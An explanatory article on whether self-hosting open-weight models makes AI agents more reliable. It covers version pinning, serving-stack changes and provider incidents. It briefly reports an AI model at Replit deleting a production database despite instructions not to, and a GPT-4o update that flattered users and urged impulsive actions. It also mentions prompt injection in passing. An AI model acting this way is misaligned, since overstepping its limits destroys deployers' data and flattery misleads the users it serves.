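# Self-hosting AI models for agent reliability: version pinning, local logging, isolation and reproducibility

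## What self-hosting is and which parts of an agent it lets a deployer fix

Self-hosting an AI model means running it on machines whose software the user controls, instead of sending each request to the company that trained it. This is possible only if the user can get the model's trained parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models but do not release the parameters. Other developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen, publish parameters for anyone to download and run. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

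The choice to self-host matters more now that companies use models as agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions such as running commands or sending messages. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for what it does. The provider is the company that trains a model and serves it to customers from its own machines. An agent that passed every test in March can behave differently in April because someone, often not the deployer, has changed one of its parts. Supporters of self-hosting think it makes agents more reliable for this reason, while critics think it solves a small part of the problem at a high price. Much of their disagreement is about what the parts are and who can change each of them.

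### The parts of a working agent

Suppose a software company has an agent that sorts support tickets and corrects the customer database. A customer writes that the company has billed them twice. A program fetches the ticket, puts standing instructions in front of it ("never delete a record; pass refunds above $100 to a person") and sends the text to a language model. The model's output is a database query for the customer's payments. The program runs the query, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The next output marks one payment as a duplicate. The program checks that the amount is below the $100 limit, writes the change to the database and closes the ticket.

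Six parts of an agent matter here. The first is the weights, the model's trained parameters, which are stored as files holding billions of numbers. The model uses them to compute, from a given text, a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers usually record the logarithm of that probability, called the logprob. Weights are the easiest part to freeze because a deployer who has the files can check them for changes by computing a hash, a short code that differs if even one number has changed.

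The serving stack is the software and hardware between the weights and the output. It includes the inference engine (the program that does the arithmetic), the numerical format, the routing of requests among machines and any filters. The stack affects results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models through five popular inference engines and a reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts and processor type the same, and had every engine pick the most probable token at each step. The widest gap in their main tests was for a small model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference implementation and 61.9% on the Ollama engine. On the same problems, the scores of the larger Qwen3 30B stayed within a tenth of a point on every engine. When they switched to another type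 of processor, the gaps between engines grew slightly, to as much as 17.2 points.

Servers also process requests in batches to save time, and batching can slightly change the numerical results. Pape and colleagues saw such changes in two engines when they increased the batch size from one request to four. A stack is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result doesn't depend on which other requests are in the batch.

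The standing instructions are the system prompt. *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (Skelton, 2026), an article for the cloud company DigitalOcean, points out that a hosting company can add a system prompt of its own that the customer never sees. A system prompt can matter a good deal. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, reports that one model, Chocolatine, needed a custom prompt to perform comparably with the rest.

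The harness is the program that fetched the ticket, ran the query and checked the refund limit. *Harness Engineering* (2026) credits the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to Trivedy's articles for the software company LangChain early in 2026. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter test with four conditions. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model an interface to perceive and change something outside itself; manage what enters and leaves the model's context (the text it receives); and include at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The refund limit meets the last condition if the program enforces it, but the sentence "never delete a record" does not, because it is only an instruction to the model.

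Tools are the functions that the harness can call, such as a database query or a service that sends email. Outside data is whatever comes in while the agent works, such as tickets, database rows and web pages. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts prompts, tools and model settings as parts of the harness. Separating them is more useful here because different people can change them.

### From a provider's app to an air gap

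A deployer has the least control in a provider's app such as ChatGPT, where the provider runs almost everything. OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May 2026 and began to roll out another, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. Administrators can partly control which models their staff see, but only among those OpenAI still offers.

Companies that build their own agents usually reach the model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Every request includes a model name, and some names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company repointed its alias chat-latest on 7 October 2026 and plans to keep updating it. Google has similar aliases and promises two weeks' notice by email before it switches the model behind one. A silent change is a change in a hosted model's behaviour that its users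 did not hear about in advance.

A dated snapshot ties the model name to a single release, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Providers are phasing out the date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the Claude 4.6 generation, a name without a date, such as claude-opus-5, refers to one fixed set of weights. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, the undated gpt-6-astra. The term "dated snapshot" covers these undated names too, because the provider does not switch them to another release.

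Choosing such a name is a form of version pinning, which means fixing an exact version of a component so that it changes only when the deployer decides. It fixes the model's weights but not the serving stack. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model stays the same, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking its inference stack, and told customers that the weights were the same. In September it fixed an image-encoding bug in two newer models and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

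There is some evidence of how often the backend behind a pinned model name changes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request 11,600 times to each of several OpenAI models between March and May 2026 and recorded the code that OpenAI attaches to each reply to identify the backend configuration. The four dated snapshots among them each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so many of these differences may not have affected the output. A pin also lasts only as long as the provider keeps the model in service. A notice dated 2 June 2026 on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave users of three image models until 1 December to switch models.

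Open weights let a deployer use a model without depending on its original provider, but the model may still run on another company's machines. A third-party host is a company that serves open-weight models it did not train, using software its customers do not control. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 companies offering models through AI Ping, a service run by the researchers' employer. Of these, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices for the same model tended to be similar across hosts, while speed, maximum text length and error handling varied much more. The study did not test whether the answers were equally good.

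A model may not run the same way on every host, because hosts can save money by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. The compar:IA team warns that some hosts may do this without saying so. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, picks a host at random for each new request, favoring better performers, so two requests sent an hour apart may go to different companies' machines. Customers can narrow the choice by numerical format, according to OpenRouter's *provider routing* guide, but they cannot install or freeze the software that runs the model.

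Self-hosting requires model weights that the deployer can download. The deployer may run them on rented machines with an inference engine of its own choosing, but the cloud company can still replace or reclaim the hardware. Owning the hardware removes that dependence. The last step is an air gap, which means the system has no network connection to the outside world. Someone would then have to carry support tickets in and replies out, which might suit sorting an archive but would hardly suit a live support desk. An air gap is different from a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. A deployer can put an agent's tools in a sandbox regardless of who runs the model.

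Self-hosters can also usually read the code they freeze. Of the 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues catalogued in January 2026, 121 were for self-hosting, and all but one of those were open source. All 51 managed platforms were proprietary. However, the main code of 43 self-hosted projects had not changed for six months, so a deployer who freezes an engine may have to maintain it alone.

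The table sets out who can change each part of the ticket agent. Only the last three rows are self-hosting.

| Arrangement | Weights | Serving stack | System prompt | Harness | Tools | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's app | Provider | Provider | Provider; deployer can add instructions | Provider | Provider; deployer can connect some | Customers, deployer |
| API alias | Provider, by repointing the name | Provider | Deployer; provider can add text | Deployer, unless the provider runs it | Deployer, outside services | Customers, deployer |
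| Dated snapshot | No one, until the provider retires it | Provider | Deployer; provider can add text | Deployer, unless the provider runs it | Deployer, outside services | Customers, deployer |
| Open weights, third-party host | Host | Host | Deployer; host can add text | Deployer | Deployer, outside services | Customers, deployer |
| Open weights, rented machines | Deployer | Deployer; cloud company for hardware | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, outside services | Customers, deployer |
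| Open weights, owned hardware | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, outside services | Customers, deployer |
| Owned hardware, air gap | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, from material that people carry in |

A company that moves its agent from a dated snapshot to its own hardware gains control of the serving stack, can keep the weights for as long as it likes and rules out hidden additions to the prompt. It gains little extra control over the harness or outside data. Most companies that use an API already control their harness, unless they let the provider run it. OpenAI has offered to run it since September 2026 through its Agents API, and on 30 October it changed how that harness condenses long conversations by default. Customers will also keep writing kinds of tickets that nobody tested, wherever the model runs.

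A deployer who controls a part may also change it. Before switching to a newer model, the deployer would run a regression suite, a fixed set of test tasks (such as two hundred old tickets with known right answers) used to catch behaviour that has got worse.

### Reliability and safety

A reliable agent does the same acceptable thing each time, while a safe agent does no serious harm. People use the words loosely, and the two qualities often go together, but an agent can have either without the other.

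In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide agent reliability into four parts, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. Consistency means that repeated runs give similar results. Robustness means that the agent still performs well when a tool fails or a user phrases the request differently. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety, which they define narrowly, is a limit on how bad the failures are. They average the first three into an overall reliability score and report safety separately.

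Their measure of consistency gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails, as well as to one that always succeeds. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 in both those cases and 0 when the agent succeeds half the time. If the ticket agent overwrites the wrong customer's address on every run, it is perfectly consistent, and a deployer who freezes all its parts will preserve the fault.

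Harm can also come from an agent that passes all its tests. Suppose the system prompt contains a rule to merge accounts that share an email address. The agent follows it correctly every time, but because the rule is wrong, members of the same household begin to see one another's bills. By contrast, an agent that gives up on a third of its tickets and hands them to a person is unreliable but fairly safe.

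Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because averages hide rare disasters. Their safety score is one minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the expected severity of the violation, where a severity of 1 is the worst. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of a hundred, with the worst consequences each time, scores 0.99, which looks excellent even if the agent is deleting records it was told to keep. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint that high scores on other measures cannot offset.

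### Accidents and misuse

An accident is harm that nobody intended. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses the agent to cause. An employee might have the ticket agent extract customers' payment details, or an outsider might submit a ticket containing text the model treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

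Their reliability measures cover natural variation and incidental faults but not attacks, so a good score is no evidence that an agent will withstand an attacker. Control of the serving stack also affects accidents and misuse differently. A provider that tightens its misuse filters may stop an attack on one customer's agent but cause another's to refuse ordinary tickets. A self-hosting deployer avoids refusals caused by a provider's filter changes but has to supply its own defence against attacks. The choice of engine affects that defence too. Pape and colleagues found that the small DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points from one engine to another, with the weights unchanged.

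## Three views on who should run an agent's model

Companies that sell self-hosting software say an agent is safer when its deployer runs the model (the control view). Companies that sell hosted AI say specialists will run it better (the provider view). Security firms and lawyers more often say that whether self-hosting is safer depends on how well the deployer does it (the competence view).

Nearly everyone who publicly argues for one of these views sells something that goes with it. That is a good reason to check each argument for gaps, but not to dismiss it, because the sellers have also seen many of these systems fail.

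### The control view

Red Hat, which sells a platform called OpenShift AI for running models on a company's own machines, contrasts agents with chatbots. Someone who gets a slightly wrong answer from a chatbot can rephrase the question, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone notices it. In one example, an agent tells a customer that refunds are available for 90 days, when the limit is 30. The customer returns a $280 product on day 47, citing the agent, and the company honours the return. In another, an agent keeps retrying a failed request and creates 43 duplicate tickets.

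Red Hat also cares about who decides when the parts of an agent change. A company that builds on OpenAI's interface has to accept OpenAI's changes to prices, features or behaviour whenever they come, while a company that runs the model itself can choose when and whether to change. The company running its own model also keeps the whole record of a failure, including the prompt and the false answer, so its investigators don't depend on what a provider has retained and is willing to share.

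According to NVIDIA's *Do you have to run your own model to freeze AI behavior?*, updated in August 2026, a deployer that wants to keep the behaviour it trusts has to preserve the test results, prompts, guardrails and deployment environment that produced it, as well as the weights. NVIDIA sells the chips that many self-hosters use, and the page recommends NVIDIA's own open Nemotron models.

Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, starts instead with data. Morgan heads Ollama, which makes software for running open models, and reports that business leaders ask, "Where does my data go when I use these models?" Some services charge less in return for the right to train on what customers send, others keep nothing, and many fall in between. Morgan worries that an agent can send a company's source code to the wrong kind of service without any developer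 having decided that it should. Morgan's remedy is to give companies the choice of running an open model themselves or picking a host they trust.

Mozilla.ai, which is building Otari, an open-source tool for managing models and agents, objects to what providers hide from developers. Its article *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes two settings in OpenAI's API, one that carries a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and one that condenses long conversations. With both switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. But the condensed record is encrypted, so developers can store it and send it back to OpenAI, but cannot read it or use it with another company's model. Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' reasoning.

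These companies stress different things, but their points fit into one argument:

1. An agent's output takes effect in the world. A model that generates a tool call, in Red Hat's words, "isn't suggesting an action—it's executing one".
2. A change to the model or its serving stack can therefore alter what the agent does to customers, money and records.
3. When a provider runs the model, changes come "on OpenAI's timeline, not its own", as Red Hat says of a company that builds on OpenAI. The deployer may have no chance to review them first.
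4. Engineers already expect four things of any system that can do damage: someone reviews each change, records show what happened, failures stay contained, and investigators can replay a failure to find its cause.
5. A deployer can meet these demands in full only by running the model itself, which NVIDIA calls "the strongest way to freeze behavior you must own". *The argument depends on this premise.*
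6. Therefore, a deployer whose agent can do serious damage is safer running the model itself.

Most people on every side would agree that agents act and that engineers should review changes to them, but they disagree about whether a deployer needs to own the model to do so. A customer of a hosted model can choose a dated snapshot, log every request and reply, restrict the agent's tools and rerun a regression suite. NVIDIA concedes that a provider's version pinning and notice periods "can be enough for low-risk workflows", and limits its argument to regulated, customer-facing or long-lived systems. Mozilla.ai proposes keeping an agent's memory in a form the developer can read and move, which people who use hosted models can also do.

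Red Hat's examples also involve failures that no change of model caused. The agent made up the refund policy, and a frozen copy of the same model could make it up again. Red Hat acknowledges that self-hosting does not prevent such errors and says guardrails have to catch them. It also says that most teams chose hosted models because self-hosted open-weight models were not reliable enough for agents, and it describes this gap as an engineering problem that it is closing. The refund example therefore supports keeping good records and checking an agent's promises before customers see them. The case for freezing the model needs examples of working agents that failed because someone else changed the model.

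### The provider view

Gates, chief architect at the data-reconciliation software company Duco, writes that "You can run AI on-premise - just not the best AI" in *Running on-premise in an agentic world*, an opinion article for the technology site TechRadar. The models a firm can run on its own machines keep improving, but so do the leading models, which it can't run there. Gates recommends that firms rely on a specialist partner with a cloud platform.

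Gates also argues that self-hosting causes problems after installation. Upgrades are expensive and disruptive, so firms put them off and stay on old versions too long, and their chips age too. Engineers spend their time adjusting tools, fixing breakdowns and assessing new models instead of working on the firm's own products. In *Why locally hosted models are not the answer*, Whitehouse (2026) makes a similar case from a chief technology officer's perspective, arguing that local models keep data private and avoid charges per token but reason less well and need a lot of memory.

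Some support for this view comes from people who favour open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that the host of a proprietary model can roll out a fix to everyone, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the deployers who choose to install it. The framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so Z.AI is conceding a point against its own commercial interest.

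Providers' own practice supplies an example: customers did not have to install anything to get OpenAI's September fix for its image-encoding bug. The argument in full is:

1. Keeping a model running well takes specialists. For most companies this is, in Gates's words, "expensive maintenance of something that isn't your business".
2. A provider serves many customers, so it is likely to notice a fault or a new kind of attack sooner than any one of them would.
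3. It can then repair the fault for all of them at once.
4. It adds safeguards that deployers would otherwise have to build, such as monitoring for misuse, and it can close abusive accounts.
5. The strongest models are available only as hosted services.
6. A customer who needs an agent's behaviour to stay the same can choose a dated snapshot. *The argument depends on this premise.*
7. Therefore, most deployers will get a safer and more reliable agent from a provider than from their own machines.

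The snapshot matters so much because a quick repair is also a change that the customer has not reviewed. Gates counts it as an advantage that when a cloud platform adds a new model, "The security review doesn't go back to zero" and staff can use the model the same day. Red Hat would see this as the danger. A support agent running on a model that nobody at the company has tested may do better on average but still mishandle the kind of ticket that matters most. Defenders of the provider view can answer that objection only if customers can keep using their current model when they want to.

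Even then, a customer cannot have everything on the list at once. A repair that requires new weights will not reach a snapshot, so the customer has to move to a newer model and test the agent again, much as a self-hoster would. Repairs to the provider's filters or routing do reach users of a snapshot, whether they want them or not. A firm that follows Gates's advice and hires a specialist partner adds another company that can change its agent.

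Mozilla.ai treats its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a warning about lock-in, but they also suggest that a model can do much better with the memory its provider designed for it. Deployers who refuse that memory to keep control may lose some performance, unless they can build something comparable.

### The competence view

Maor (2026) partly accepts the case for open-weight models in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, an article for the trade publication SecurityWeek. Companies adopt these models for lower costs, privacy and greater control, but many do not deal with the risks that come with them. Maor advises that governance "should walk in lockstep with deployment". On this view, whether a company benefits from greater control depends on how it uses that control.

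Lawyers and security companies have described what a self-hoster takes on. The security company Zentera writes, "Download the weights and every one of those responsibilities transfers to you," referring to the provider's safety work, such as filtering and monitoring. Providers also often promise to cover certain losses their models cause. The law firm Cooley writes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that a self-hosted deployment may have no such promise, whether the output infringes a copyright or is wrong. If the ticket agent tells a customer something false and costly, its deployer may have to bear the loss alone. Cooley advises human review, documentation and technical checks.

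Control also gives deployers new ways to do damage by accident. A company might fine-tune a model (train it further) on its old tickets to improve its work. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. If that happened to the company's model, the agent would do better on the regression suite, and the company wouldn't know that its safety training had weakened unless the suite included some requests the agent should refuse.

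Kapoor and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers and users of open models had no clear agreement on who was responsible for safety. They asked developers to state which precautions they had taken and which they were leaving to others, so that none would be missed.

The argument for the competence view is shorter than the others:

1. Running the model lets a deployer freeze, record, isolate and replay its agent, but someone still has to do each of these things and do it properly.
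2. A deployer that leaves a provider must also replace the safeguards and support that the provider supplied.
3. Many deployers do neither.
4. How well a deployer tests, monitors and restricts its agent affects the result more than who runs the model. *The argument depends on this premise.*
5. Therefore, self-hosting helps deployers that do the work and harms those that don't.

Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* reaches nearly the same conclusion, saying that whether self-managed models are a better choice depends on "which models you're running and how effectively you can monitor them". Palo Alto Networks and Cato Networks, where Maor is chief security strategist, both sell security products, so both stand to gain if customers believe their own oversight is the weak point.

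*Shadow AI Governance Lags as AI Adoption Soars* (2025), a Cato Networks survey of more than 600 IT leaders, bears on the premise that many deployers neglect the work. It found that 69% had no formal system for tracking AI adoption and 26% had tools to monitor AI use. But the survey was mostly about staff using unapproved AI tools. A company that buys its own hardware and assigns engineers to run a model is not typical of the organisations surveyed, and may be much better organised.

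A harder problem is that the competence view can be too easy to agree with, since nobody thinks a badly run system is as good as a well-run one. It competes with the other two views only when it claims that practice matters more than hosting. If that claim is right, two companies with equally good testing and monitoring should see similar results from their agents, even if one uses a hosted snapshot and the other runs the model on its own machines. If the control view is right, the self-hosting company should do noticeably better, and if the provider view is right, it should do noticeably worse.

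Cato's chief executive makes an argument that points to a similar conclusion. In *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity*, a commentary for Fortune, Kramer (2026) says that companies' top security challenge is controlling how agents interact with users, other agents, data and applications. Deployers exercise most of that control through the harness and the tools, which they can manage wherever the model runs. A self-hoster's skill matters more in areas such as the choice of engine, because a deployer who never compares engines will not know that a poor choice has made the model worse.

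### Reliability in the debate on releasing weights

Whether developers should release their weights is a separate and older argument. By the end of July 2026, more than 200 companies had urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Propelex's *Washington Is Debating Open-Weight AI. It's Already Running in Your Environment* (2026). Objections to release are mostly about misuse. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) writes that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily, and cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models.

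Participants in this argument often use marginal-risk analysis, which estimates how much harm an open release makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

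The researchers applied the steps to hackers who use AI to find flaws in software. They judged the marginal risk low because hackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and they knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models this way. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce. The judgement on hacking dates from February 2024, when models were far weaker, but the method is still useful.

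That framework defines marginal risk as added risk from intentional misuse, so it does not count accidents such as an agent deleting a customer database by mistake. A footnote also sets aside scenarios in which AI takes over. The benefits Kapoor and colleagues list do not include more reliable products for deployers. The closest is a benefit for science, because researchers need continued access to a particular model to reproduce one another's results, and closed developers have undermined this by retiring models regularly. A deployer with a failed agent run has much the same need, but the paper does not extend the point to business use. It also offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, so adding reliability to the list would not by itself change its conclusions.

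The other well-known analysis from 2024 is a report to the US president by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The NTIA defined marginal risks as those unique to models with widely available weights, relative to closed models and other existing technologies. This definition does not require anyone to intend harm, so accidents could count. The report's five broad categories are public safety; societal risks and wellbeing; competition, innovation and research; geopolitics; and uncertainty about the future. None is specifically about accidents or the reliability of deployers' own systems. In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the NTIA advised that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights at that time.

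Tse and colleagues do count accidents, and they name two kinds that open release makes worse: safety training that wears away during fine-tuning, and flaws that spread from one popular model into many products and stay there because deployers don't install the fix. They leave out loss of control because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release increases it. The benefits they list include privacy and offline use, but not a model that stays the same until its deployer chooses to change it.

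This omission matters because the stable model and the missing fix have the same cause. No one can push a change into a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine. This protects a working agent from updates that would break it, but it also blocks updates that would repair a dangerous flaw. Kapoor and colleagues list the inability to take a model back as a distinctive property of open release. Critics of open release see this as a danger, but for a company whose agent depends on the model, it guarantees continued access.

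A fair comparison would also count benefits at the margin. Suppose the ticket agent would have ten harmful model changes a year on an alias, two on a dated snapshot and none on the company's own machines. Compared with the alias, self-hosting prevents all ten, but the company could avoid eight of them by switching to the snapshot's name in its requests. The marginal benefit of self-hosting is therefore two fewer harmful changes a year, minus any new failures the company causes by running the model badly.

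Reliability is also a weaker argument for public release than it may seem, because a deployer can freeze a model with its own copy of the weights, whether or not anyone else has one. Tse and colleagues suggest controlled downloads for approved users as one alternative to full release. A bank that got its copy that way could store it, test it and replay its failures just as well, but it would lack the assurance that comes with public weights, since a private licence can end. Once weights are public, a company that downloads them to sort support tickets adds almost nothing to the risk that someone else will misuse them, so its choice concerns its own customers and its own mistakes.

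### Five questions that divide the views

1. Do hosted models change without notice, even when the customer has chosen a fixed name? The control view needs such changes to be common enough, and large enough, to break agents that worked. If they are rare or trivial, a snapshot gives most deployers what they want from freezing.

2. Does freezing a model keep an agent reliable? Supporters of the control view expect a tested agent to go on behaving as it did in the tests. Gates would reply that the firm is falling behind better models, and the customers, tools and data around the agent will keep changing in any case.

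3. Can a deployer that owns the model rerun a failure and see it happen again? Replay is among the strongest attractions of self-hosting for an engineer. If small numerical differences can send the same agent down a different path, though, a saved copy of every part may not be enough.

4. What can a deployer record locally that a provider does not show? Red Hat promises a complete audit trail, and Mozilla.ai objects that providers encrypt the reasoning. Gates maintains that a well-designed cloud platform can enforce audit trails just as rigorously. The competence view adds the question of whether anyone will read them.

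5. Does isolation from the network depend on owning the model? A sandbox for the agent's tools does not, but a hosted model always needs a connection to its provider. The control view gains from isolation only to the extent that this one remaining connection is where the harm would come from.

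## Do hosted models change without notice?

Hosted models do change without notice. The changes occur in different parts of an agent, and a dated snapshot protects a deployer from only some of them. The evidence comes from incidents that providers have explained and from researchers' attempts to detect changes from outside.

### GPT-4 in 2023

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by asking each version whether the same 1,000 numbers were prime, with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version answered only yes or no, despite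 the instruction.

The study's first draft reported a far larger fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers and found that, instead of really checking, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour, meaning what it did with a particular prompt, had changed, but that the study gave no evidence that it had become less capable.

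The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always answers "composite" scores 50% on it, which is roughly what the June version scored. The revision answers only part of the criticism, because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30 from their test.

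A change in behaviour can break an agent even if the model is as capable as before. Chen and colleagues found that the June versions made more formatting mistakes when they wrote code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the newer GPT-4 was adding explanatory text around its code, and that nobody had checked whether the code was right. This is a fair objection to calling the model worse, but a harness that sends the output straight to an interpreter would fail because of the added text, even if the code were right. Chen and colleagues also tested a simple agent that answered questions by combining several facts. It did better in June than in March with GPT-4, but worse with GPT-3.5.

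Pinning a dated snapshot would have protected a deployer from all of this. OpenAI openly offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the researchers could compare them. The study shows how much an agent's behaviour may shift when a deployer moves from one release to the next, or when an alias switches releases automatically. It contains no evidence that OpenAI changed a model behind a fixed name.

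### Updates to the model in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced this to new training, which had changed the model's weights (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). One of several adjustments was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers.

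OpenAI had tested the update and tried it on a small number of users, with good results. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began reverting to the previous version, which took about a day.

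The update does not seem to have changed the dated snapshots in the API. OpenAI describes it as a change to ChatGPT, and Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on the day of the release that developers could not yet get it through the API. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, which would have included the sycophantic one. Because these reports conflict, it is unclear whether customers who used the alias received the update, though some may have had it for a few days.

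Ristea and Mavroudis use this episode to argue that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o could no longer tell whether their findings applied. Their argument holds for anyone who tested ChatGPT, and perhaps for anyone who tested the alias. The update would not have invalidated results from a dated snapshot.

However, customers who pin a snapshot may have to wait for improvements. OpenAI had updated the same alias a month earlier to follow instructions more accurately and handle coding tasks better. It planned to bring these improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks", according to an OpenAI notice copied in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025). Until then, developers could get them only through the alias, which OpenAI could again point to a different model. Software developer Willison (2025) adds in the blog entry *27th March 2025* that the alias cost twice as much per input token as the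 regular GPT-4o.

OpenAI still changes its aliases often. According to its changelog, it introduced chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and updated it four times by 7 October. The 28 May update came with a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes as less prone to overly long or bullet-heavy answers. Most people would welcome that change, but it could break a harness written to extract bullet points. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. A deployer who chooses chat-latest anyway has notice that it will change, but not of when or how.

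### Faults in the serving stack

Pinning a snapshot did not protect users from three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them as faults in infrastructure, routing and compilation. Requests for the right model went to badly configured servers, or the servers selected the wrong tokens from the model's results. Anthropic had not released new weights under an old name.

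The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers it was preparing for texts of up to a million tokens. The fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

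An agent could be affected more than the average rate suggests, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. An agent that started on the wrong server was therefore likely to stay there. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. Two deployers who had pinned the same model could therefore have had very different rates of misrouting, depending on where they bought it.

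The other two faults involved Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware on which Anthropic runs Claude. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and syntax errors in code. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

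The last fault was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the bug sometimes made that method drop the most probable one. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, and they exposed it when they removed the workaround in August. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

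Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API among the affected services. The company took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, *17th September 2025*, 2025). Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic had many user reports, but they described different symptoms on different platforms, and its engineers couldn't connect them to a cause. This weakens one premise of the provider view, that a company with many customers will notice a fault sooner than any one of them.

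Self-hosters would have avoided these particular faults, though their own engines and compilers can have bugs too. But they can test a new version of the serving software before using it and keep the old one if the tests fail.

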